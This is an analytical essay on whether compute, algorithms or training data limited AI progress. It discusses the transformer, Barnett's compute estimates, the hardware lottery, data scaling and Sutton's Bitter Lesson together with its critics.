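For an ordinary sentence, attention takes less computation than a recurrent network, and fewer of its steps have to run one after another. For a long document it takes more computation, but a parallel chip can still finish sooner.

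Vaswani and colleagues wanted this advantage. They wrote that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples", and named three other recent designs that also aimed to reduce sequential computation. Several groups were therefore trying to replace recurrence at about the same time, which is good evidence that the chips influenced the direction of research.

Their results on English-to-German translation were also much cheaper:

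| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Several of these combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| The best convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The smaller transformer trained in twelve hours on eight graphics processors. The table's last column effectively measures chip time, because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and their estimated speed. The figure for a network that left its chips waiting could include operations it never performed, so the table doesn't separate the advantage of needing less calculation from the advantage of suiting the hardware.

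### The transformer on the machines of 2000

Top supercomputer speeds rose about 260-fold between Moravec's machine of 1997 and Blue Gene/L in 2005. If that growth was steady, the best machine of 2000 would have performed about 8 trillion operations a second. At full speed, it could have trained the smaller transformer in five days, while a desktop computer doing a billion operations a second would have needed about a century.

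A desktop computer in 2000 could have run a smaller test. In the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP, which would have taken the desktop twelve days. The LSTM would have taken three months. So a student in 2000 who had been given the transformer's design could have found that it was better.

The student would have been much less likely to come up with the transformer. On a computer that carries out most of its instructions in order, an LSTM loses little time by waiting for each step to finish before starting the next, so the student would have lacked the main practical reason to drop recurrence. The transformer also uses parts that other researchers published only in 2015 and 2016, such as shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer and a training rule that adapts the step size for each weight. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible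 to scale up a transformer with the older training rule and large batches of examples, though they cite later work in which careful settings almost removed the difference between the two rules.

Beating an LSTM would not have impressed many people either, because the leading translation systems relied on phrase statistics. As late as 2015, the only neural entry in the field's annual contest lost to such systems. By 2017, most of the entries were neural. So the hardware existed in a few places in 2000, but it gave nobody in AI a reason to look for the transformer design.

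### More experiments

One way in which faster machines might produce ideas is by letting people try more of them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements in pretraining that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced it, where the paper gave enough detail. These are some of his estimates:

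| Improvement | Year | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting rare words into common pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 |
| The transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| A newer type of neuron | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| The Chinchilla correction | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The compute per improvement grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that took a negligible number of operations. Compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Yet Barnett found that about half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible if nobody could have used more compute than GPT-2's training took, or owned more than eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022.

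Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still required a very large machine to test. One method of spreading training over many chips was developed on hardware about 5,600 times as fast as the eight processors used for the transformer.

Barnett's figures seem to count against the idea that discoveries depend on huge computers, but he is careful about what he measured. Published papers leave out most failed experiments. Vaswani and colleagues credit their co-author Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants", but their paper reports about twenty. Barnett also excludes the compute used in earlier work that an idea built on and in later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have used it more efficiently, so his figures don't establish the minimum that each discovery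 required.

Even the published experiments would have been hard to run in 2000. By Barnett's count, the experiments in the transformer paper would have occupied the world's best machine for two months. The paper's own method, which counts nearly the full capacity of the chips, gives closer to five months. In 2017 the same work took between one and three weeks on one eight-processor machine. Cheap compute made the transformer an ordinary research project, which is how Moravec expected hardware to help.

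### Ideas that suit the chips

Hardware can also affect which ideas survive. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost for decades is neural networks. Ordinary processors were good at following complicated instructions in sequence but poor at multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the special AI machines of the 1980s were designed for programs that reasoned by logical rules. Graphics processors turned out to suit neural networks. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

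LeCun's group trained a multilayer network on a workstation in 1989, so Hooker overstates the case when she says this was impossible on ordinary processors. But she is right that operations per second are an incomplete measure. Moravec's charts treated computing power as a single quantity, and a supercomputer could have had plenty of it while being poorly suited to neural networks.

The transformer shows some signs of having won the hardware lottery. Vaswani and colleagues considered two ways of scoring words against each other and chose the one that runs faster in practice, because it uses table multiplication, which programmers had already optimised for the chips. That method worked less well than the other with long keys, so they added the division in step 3 to correct it.

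Luck with the hardware can't be the whole explanation, however. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations instead of hours, so their LSTM wasn't penalized for leaving chips idle, and the transformer still performed better. Better tuning might have helped the LSTM, but it would have had to close a gap they estimate at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

Designs that lost out are harder to judge. Hooker describes capsule networks, a vision design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, another way of generating text, now that manufacturers optimise chips for transformers. Nobody knows whether either design would have won on hardware built for it. If either would have, software has followed hardware in a less welcome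 sense than Moravec had in mind, because researchers also passed over a better design that didn't suit the available chips.

### Sutskever on ideas and compute

Ilya Sutskever was one of AlexNet's three designers and later OpenAI's chief scientist. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could build only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. "So the bottleneck was compute," he said.

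He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas they couldn't order researchers to have a breakthrough. They therefore all did the same thing, and there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He argued that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics processors and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he thought equal to about two of today's.

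Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it as they saw it work with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which one was the next transformer without its rivals' compute. Sutskever answered that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to convince itself and others. The company had raised $3 billion, much less than the largest laboratories, so he has an interest in thinking that this is enough.

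Patel's objection is the stronger argument, because some advantages appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Researchers would normally discard such a method after the first test. The transformer was already ahead at 10^15 FLOP, so it was not an extreme case. The Chinchilla correction is a better example, and the experiments behind it took about a third as much compute as training GPT-3.

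Sutskever also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Scaling has kept bringing improvements in the year since, as METR's time horizons show. Much of that progress came with reinforcement learning, which Sutskever counts as a different recipe from pretraining, so he could still be right about ideas, but a shortage of them has not yet slowed the field down.

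### Brain scans and trial and error

Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software of intelligence by scanning the brain and copying its regions. Vaswani and colleagues explained their design without mentioning the brain. They justified using attention by three criteria: the total amount of calculation, how much of it could run in parallel, and how many steps a signal needs to get from one word to another.

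The transformer's designers settled its details through ordinary engineering, starting with a good idea and comparing many variants by experiment. A model with one set of attention weights scored 0.9 BLEU points lower than a model with the best number of sets, but 32 sets were also worse than eight. Two ways of encoding word order gave nearly identical results, so they kept the one they hoped would cope better with long texts.

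In one respect the transformer is less like the brain than an LSTM is. People hear a sentence one word at a time and keep some kind of running memory of it, as an LSTM does. They don't compare every word of a long document with every other word at once, the way a transformer does.

But neuroscience did contribute some ideas, including the artificial neuron and convolution. Sutskever also credits the brain with the idea of representing a concept by a pattern across many units, and says that inspiration from the brain still guides what he chooses to work on. Hooker notes that in the early 1980s researchers used biological evidence to argue that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. They were right, but such hardware didn't become cheap until about twenty years later.

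All of these are general principles that scientists knew before anyone could scan a brain in the detail Kurzweil wanted. The transformer's designers still had to work out almost all of the design themselves. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's regions by about 2031, so that part of his forecast could still come true. Even if it does, engineers will have built systems that prove major theorems without those models. His other suggestion, that large neural networks might learn by reading, was much closer to what happened.

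### AI systems as researchers

Until recently, people could use compute to run experiments but not to choose which ones to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems make that choice on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training text or training a small language model. The system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget, and compared the AI systems with the best human attempt on each problem.

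Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37): it typically needed less than half as much computing time on experiments to reach the same result. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores improved no faster than before, doubling every 14.6 months.

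A laboratory can now use its computers to do the researcher's work as well as to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn treat better judgement as equivalent to faster hardware, so a model that is twice as efficient counts the same as a chip that runs twice as fast. Using computers for research makes Moravec's claim that software follows hardware more plausible than it was in 1976, when a person had to think of each new idea. It also makes compute and methods harder to separate, since more of the methods will be products of compute.

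The test covers only part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and picked ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. The budget also limits the test. At full speed, 40 hours on an H100 comes to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, more than three times Barnett's figure for the transformer paper. That would be enough to find another advance like the transformer, if one exists that is already better at small scale. But a researcher who proposed the Chinchilla correction within the same budget would have seen almost no benefit.

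## Training data: whether anyone foresaw the need for it

In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer would need a speed of 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes of memory to match the human brain, but he gave no figure for the examples it would have to learn from. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text. If a shortage of data held AI back as well as a shortage of computing, the hardware-bottleneck thesis omits one of the main causes, unless cheap computers also produced the data.

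### What Moravec and Kurzweil expected

Moravec expected large training sets. He noted that programmers had written every detail of robot programs that filled a few hundred thousand bytes, but that programs of tens of millions of bytes got most of their content from examples. He predicted that big computers at the factory would "process large training sets under careful human supervision", and that manufacturers would copy the results into huge numbers of robots with weaker processors. Companies now build language models in much the same way, with one very expensive training run and any number of copies.

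Moravec's example of a training set was much smaller than GPT-3's. It was the hundreds of hours of speech used to train Sphinx II, which thousands of volunteers recorded in return for pizza and ice cream. At an ordinary speaking rate, 300 hours of speech is about 4 million tokens. Reading GPT-3's training text aloud would take 24 million hours, or about 2,700 years without a break. Moravec pictured people collecting training sets for one skill at a time, and he never raises the possibility in his paper that progress might have to wait for them.

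Kurzweil came closer to describing today's language models. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by the second decade of the twenty-first century, computers would read on their own and understand what they read. People could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. By 2029, he thought, computers would have read everything available, including what other machines had written.

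But he expected understanding to come first. Engineers would train neural networks, in combination with other methods, to understand language, and the finished system would then read to gain knowledge. Man's (2010) reading notes, *Ray Kurzweil, The Age of Spiritual Machines*, excerpt a passage with the same sequence. Researchers would find methods good enough to model language and knowledge, after which "the machines can venture out, read, and learn on their own." Kurzweil added that such systems would be good at faking it outside their areas of expertise, as chatbots now are. An earlier text from his company, Kurzweil Technologies, rates reading a book with understanding as about as hard as passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

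Language models reversed this order. GPT-3 began training as a network of random weights that understood nothing, and it learned language by processing text. Kurzweil was right that computers would read a large part of what people have written, and roughly right about when, but he treated this reading as a result of AI, and it turned out to be a condition for it.

In a recording held by the US National Library of Medicine, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who also worked on early AI programs, proposed that machines would become really smart only when they could read the literature directly and had spent some time in the real world. He thought they would develop slowly and expensively as long as people had to "spoon-feed them datum by datum". The obvious difficulty is that a machine might need to be smart before it could read.

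### Lenat's million statements

Douglas Lenat thought the only way around this difficulty was to do the spoon-feeding first. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd started a project to write down common sense by hand. By the time Lenat (1995) described it in *CYC*, the staff had put in about a hundred person-years and entered roughly a million statements. That averages about 10,000 statements per person per year, or forty per working day. The statements include that people can't eat while asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible but their heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

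Lenat argued from sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." "They" means the police, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". A program can't work this out without knowing something about police and demonstrators, so it needs common sense to understand text. But it can't get common sense from text that it doesn't understand. Lenat also thought that nobody writes down that noses are visible, even in children's books. He concluded that people had to supply the first million statements before the program could begin to read and learn for itself, which he expected it to start doing in the mid-1990s.

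Lenat offered a real alternative to Moravec's view. He thought AI lacked knowledge, so faster machines and the learning methods of the 1980s would not be enough. He was right that AI needed an enormous amount of knowledge about ordinary things, and in that respect he saw the problem more clearly than either Moravec or Kurzweil.

Lenat mistakenly thought that statistics could not supply this knowledge, which was a reasonable belief when statistics meant counting which words occur together. His example was a typist who writes that Huck rested his bare toes on the "warm rough wooden sock" instead of the dock. Toes and socks often occur together, so counting pairs would not catch the error. A language model, however, bases its probabilities on the whole passage, and "wooden" rarely describes a sock. Similarly, writers hardly ever state that noses are visible, but they often describe people's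 noses and mention seeing a heart mostly in accounts of surgery. A network trained to predict millions of such sentences can learn the difference even if none of them states it directly. Language models now easily handle the example of the police and the demonstrators, without having been given Lenat's statements.

### Why web text mattered

Web text needs no labels, since the text itself supplies each next token. One person labeling GPT-3's training text by hand, at ten seconds per token for eight hours a day, would need about 285,000 years. The careful human supervision Moravec described is impossible on this scale and proved unnecessary for pretraining, though companies still pay people to write and rate answers for later stages of training.

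The web is also large enough that developers can throw most of it away. OpenAI started with about 45 terabytes of compressed text from web pages and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Such filtering would have left almost nothing of a collection as small as the one for Sphinx II.

The breadth of the training data mattered as much as its size. The Sphinx II recordings were useful for little besides speech recognition, whereas web pages include recipes, court rulings, computer programs with comments, and French sentences beside their English translations. A model that learns to predict all of these gets some practice at cooking advice, law, programming and translation from one training procedure. Before this, researchers had needed a new dataset for almost every task, and Moravec had expected that to continue.

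### The argument that data was the bottleneck

Some researchers made the case for data long before GPT-3. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft published *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, which tested how well programs learned to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers, so they could train several kinds of program on up to a billion words, far more than anyone had used for this task. The programs were still improving at the largest sizes, and extra text often helped more than a better program. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

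Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google generalized the point in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less, and that researchers should use the text people already produce instead of waiting for labeled collections. This was good advice, but Google's own n-gram models had already shown the limits of data. They were built by counting word sequences in far more text than GPT-3 used, yet they had nothing like its abilities.

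The boldest version came in 2016 from the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross. His short Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares six well-known successes by how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Success | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
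| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet at recognizing objects (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program for Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind many breakthroughs had been waiting in the literature for somebody to collect the right data.

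Six cases are very few, but chance isn't the main problem with the sample. If the algorithm and the dataset had been equally likely to be the newer, the dataset would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of being newer in all six cases. The average age of the datasets stays between 2.0 and 3.2 years whichever case is left out.

The choice of dates is a bigger problem. Wissner-Gross dated the algorithms from their earliest forms but some of the datasets from their latest versions. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm to a network from 25 years earlier, though GoogLeNet included many changes that were only a few years old. Watson's documents came partly from Wikipedia, which was ten years old in 2011, but he counted them as one year old because IBM had a recent copy. Two of his datasets also fit the argument badly. Deep Blue's makers credited raw speed more than their collection of grandmaster games. The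 Atari "dataset" was a set of games, and the computer produced the training data itself by playing them.

The comparison also omits hardware. In 2012, AlexNet's basic method was 23 years old and ImageNet was three, but its graphics cards had been on sale for only about two years. If the newest input is the bottleneck, the cards were the bottleneck, and so is almost any input that engineers renew every year or two. The transformer reverses the order of method and data, since its design was new in 2017 but its English-German training data came from a 2014 contest.

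Wissner-Gross also thought the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be good enough for machines to pass standardized exams and write long creative works within a few years, given the right data. Language models did learn to pass the exams, but they used the transformer and vastly more compute. His comparison is decent evidence that old ideas can go unused for decades. It doesn't establish that a lack of data caused the delay, and Moravec made the same argument with MIPS in place of datasets.

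### Better data or better algorithms

Forecasters often divide progress in language models into growth in compute and a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of this remainder is progress in data. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says they have almost the same design and training procedure, yet Qwen3 is far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which was larger, much closer to the skills that people test, and included a lot of synthetic material on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions.

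Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have coached it for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He proposed checking his view by training both the 2022 and 2025 model designs on each year's text, with the same compute each time.

In September 2026 Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one open recipe (a network's design and its training rules and settings) and one public collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest came from OLMo 2, an open model made by the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended,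 and the newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained filter to pick out useful pages.

Patel and Han trained each model with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, because comparing losses on any one sample of text would have been unfair to models trained on different kinds of text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvement in training text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of improvement in recipes.

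Patel and Han put the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, well below the 44-fold product of these two savings. They describe the gains from text and recipes as mostly independent because a simple sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores, but the savings in compute evidently overlap more than that suggests. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since each cell of their full grid of seven recipes and seven collections rests on a single run.

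The models were tiny by current standards. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. Such a run would not have been short of text, so the experiment mostly measures the quality of the text. OpenWebText would have begun to run out with a little more than twice that compute, and GPT-3 used about 30,000 times 10^19 FLOP.

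Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models. Junk in the training text does a lot of harm to a small model because it has little capacity, but a large model can absorb almost anything, and strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. They also think that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing breakdowns that don't occur in small runs. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give good grounds for the warning about filtering. They trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and found that the best version for small models could be a poor choice for large ones.

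The benchmarks favored some kinds of text too. The Pile, which includes research papers, program code and legal opinions, scored much worse than the older OpenWebText. According to Patel and Han, this is because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Programming tests would probably have ranked the collections differently.

The result seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who explained most of Ho and colleagues' estimated 22,000-fold saving without better data. But they measured loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, whereas Millidge meant useful abilities. For example, training on exam questions can raise a model's exam scores without making it much better at predicting an ordinary web page. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied under Millidge's essay that the link between loss and useful abilities is poorly understood.

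Most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the 12-fold gain came mainly from better methods of choosing pages, which are a kind of software. As evidence about the hardware-bottleneck thesis, the gain belongs with improvements in methods, since faster computers would not have selected the pages unless somebody had also worked out how. It is still fair to call it data progress when describing what engineers spent their time on.

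### Whether data followed hardware

A defender of Moravec can reply that the data was a product of cheap computing. The web filled with text because hundreds of millions of people could afford computers, and search companies could copy that text because disks were cheap. Moravec had already noticed that memory keeps pace with speed, at about one megabyte per MIPS, because customers consider whether their next dollar is better spent on memory or speed. By this rule, enough memory to store a training set should become available at about the same time as enough speed to process it.

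The reply is correct about the history, since without cheap hardware there would have been no web of that size and no GPT-3. But the largest supercomputers of 1997 had up to a trillion bytes of memory, enough to hold GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of filtered text, so the capacity existed before the text did. The text also required a shared network, free standards for publishing on it, and twenty years of people writing for one another without pay, and a laboratory that bought a faster computer in 1997 did nothing to speed this up.

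Whether the reply rescues the thesis depends on whose hardware is meant. Moravec attributed thirty years of slow progress to the limited power of the machines that ran AI programs. That claim could be false, because giving AI researchers more computing power might not have produced progress. If hardware also includes everybody's home computers, phones and cameras, the thesis becomes much harder to refute but much less interesting. Nearly every technical advance since 1990, including online banking, depended on cheap computers in that sense, so the thesis would explain little about AI in particular.

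A testable version of the thesis is that data will accumulate wherever computing gets cheap. This holds for English text, but much less well for languages in which few people publish online, even where computers cost the same, and models are weaker in those languages. It fails for robots, where cheap processors and cameras have not ended the shortage of recorded movements. Training data accumulated where people had their own reasons to produce and publish it, so cheap hardware was necessary for web text but is not enough to produce training data in general.

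### When the text runs short

Web text no longer keeps up with hardware. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. After ten years at those rates, there would be about a third more text and a million times more compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, training text should double whenever compute quadruples, so a developer who followed it would need to double the training text every year.

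Kim and colleagues therefore asked how far compute could substitute for text. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. The usual approach, training a larger network with more passes over the text, soon made the results worse because the network memorized the text. They got better results by pulling the weights toward zero up to thirty times as strongly as usual, which discourages memorization, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.

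Five large networks together did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large networks gives a figure of 5.17 times. Judging by the published settings, the five networks took roughly 25 to 50 times as much compute as the best single network trained in the usual way. Compute can evidently replace some text, but only inefficiently. If text has to double every year, even the full 5.17-fold saving would last only about two and a half years. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the saving to persist with more.

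Models also fail to learn everything in the text they are trained on. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2026) let models look up passages from their own training data while answering questions. On the MMLU exam questions, this helped about as much as using five times more pretraining compute. Better learning methods might therefore let models learn considerably more from existing web text.

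Synthetic data is training material that a computer generates, often by having one language model write for another. Ardalani and colleagues tested web pages that a model had rewritten as clearer prose, as questions and answers, or as textbook chapters. Mixtures of rewritten and original pages did better than either alone, and the best proportions changed with scale. Rewriting a page about volcanoes can't reliably add facts that neither the page nor the model contains, but it can present the same facts in several forms, including the question-and-answer form that users and examiners want. Developers can therefore use compute to produce more training data, but they still need the original pages.

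Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text. Developers now buy or build practice environments for it. Millidge describes near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, where models practice using a browser. Developers also pay specialists to demonstrate their work. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

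Millidge compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which companies paid specialists to state their knowledge as rules. It also resembles Lenat's project in reverse, since the model now learns from text first and people fill the gaps afterwards. Millidge takes the need for so much coaching as a sign that the models lack some central ability to learn, and that progress will be slower than many people expect. A commenter on his essay replied that companies could keep identifying missing skills and building material to teach them until they had automated most jobs, with AI systems doing more and more of the building. Neither estimates the cost of covering every major occupation this way, though their disagreement depends heavily on it.

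So far the shortage of web text has not slowed AI down overall. Forethought thinks the shortage held back pretraining in 2025 but that reinforcement learning made up for it. Forethought also expects better data to become harder to produce once models surpass the best human experts, because developers will have no better human examples to copy. Models could then think for longer to write better examples, or practice on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both methods use compute to make data. They should work best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, and less well in medicine, where testing a new treatment takes patients and months.

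## Sutton's Bitter Lesson and the defence of designed structure

People choose the web pages that language models learn from and build the exercises they practice on, so a good deal of human knowledge goes into systems that supposedly learn for themselves. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have relied on such knowledge too much. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His argument has four premises:

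1. Compute keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so anyone who waits a little longer than a typical research project will have far more of it.
2. Search and learning can use as much compute as there is.
3. Built-in human knowledge improves a system at first, but the improvement levels off, and the extra complexity makes search and learning harder to apply.
4. Time spent on one approach is lost to the other, and researchers get attached to the approach they have chosen.

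Sutton concluded that general methods work best in the long run, and that designers should therefore build in only methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered, including simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

How soon the first premise matters depends on the budget. If a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year, a laboratory with a fixed budget waits about nine years for a tenfold increase, much longer than most projects last. A company whose training compute grows fivefold a year waits less than a year and a half for the same increase.

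The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose built-in knowledge lets a program match a more general rival with a tenth of the compute. If this tenfold advantage stays constant, the rival never catches up, because both programs get the same faster machines. The rival wins only if the advantage shrinks as compute grows, for example because the built-in knowledge prevents the program from learning something better. Sutton infers that the advantage does shrink from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

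### Speech recognition

In the 1970s the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. By Sutton's account, many entrants used methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which needed less of this knowledge but much more calculation.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of states that nobody can observe directly, such as the beginning, middle and end of a "k" sound. Each state has a probability of leading to each of the others and a probability of producing any given noise. Training sets these probabilities from recordings. To recognize a sentence, the program looks for the series of states that best explains what the microphone picked up.

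Sutton writes that the statistical methods won, and that over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate all of natural language processing. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, is supposed to have joked that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. Rogers (2026) quotes the remark in her slides on the Bitter Lesson. Deep learning later extended this trend, with even less built-in knowledge, more compute and huge training sets.

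The history of speech recognition was less clear-cut than Sutton's account of it. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that did best in DARPA's project in 1976, searched a network of permitted sentences and pronunciations that its designers had built from their knowledge of English. Recognizers with hidden Markov models also kept using hand-built pronunciation dictionaries.

Hidden Markov models needed an efficient algorithm as well as compute. If a program cuts one second of speech into 100 slices and each slice could belong to any of ten states, there are 10^100 possible series of states, more than any computer could ever try. An algorithm from 1967 finds the best series in about 10,000 steps by keeping only the best series leading to each state at each slice. Speech recognition is still a good example for Sutton because its long-run trend is clear, but faster machines would have achieved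 nothing by trying every series.

### How Sutton's claim differs from Moravec's

Moravec had noticed by 1998 that learning overtook hand-crafted programs as machines got faster. Sutton turned much the same observation into a general rule about which methods do best as compute grows, whereas Moravec was trying to explain why AI had made so little progress.

Sutton also doesn't say that compute alone is enough. In his account, hand-built speech recognition became a waste of time once massive computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) separates this soft version of the lesson from a hard version that some people have read into Sutton's essay, which is that scale is all anyone needs.

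Different evidence would refute Moravec and Sutton. If fast enough computers had been cheap for thirty years and nobody had found a good general method for them, Moravec's claim that software follows hardware would be hard to defend. Sutton's claim would survive, because he never said how soon anyone would find the method. Sutton would be wrong if a program full of hand-written rules beat every learning system on the largest machines and kept its lead as the machines grew. That result wouldn't contradict Moravec, who in 1976 described hand-written software that needed a faster computer.

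### Critics of the lesson

Sutton wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that this "only" left out most of the human design work, since people had designed convolution specifically to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture. He thought a network would need many orders of magnitude more resources to learn this for itself.

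Brooks also argued that missing knowledge causes errors no person would make. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could collect and label enough pictures to prevent this, but he considered that another way of building in the knowledge. He therefore wanted people to count everything a solution requires, including the human ingenuity that goes into networks and datasets, and the electricity. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

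Brooks is right that human ingenuity didn't disappear, but where people apply it matters. One convolutional design can learn to recognize digits, leopards or tumors from different sets of examples, while a rule for finding the loop in a handwritten 6 is useless for recognizing leopards. Sutton can accept that people designed the network and still say that the design contains far less knowledge about any particular task than the programs it replaced.

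Shimon Whiteson, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, objected in 2019 that the question is which knowledge to build in, not whether to build any in. He argued that researchers dropped their old assumptions because they had found better ones. His main point is hard to deny, since every network has some design, but it doesn't help researchers predict which assumptions will last. A commenter under Brooks's essay suggested the useful criterion that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. A fixed value for a knight in a chess program fails this test, because a knight is sometimes worth more than a rook.

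The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which doesn't help someone choosing a method today. Deep Blue judged positions using about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert chess knowledge, so he counts it as a hybrid of knowledge and search. He guessed that a self-taught program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He was very likely right, because even KataGo's training for Go, which was far more efficient than AlphaZero's, would have taken one of the best supercomputers of 1998 at least twenty years.

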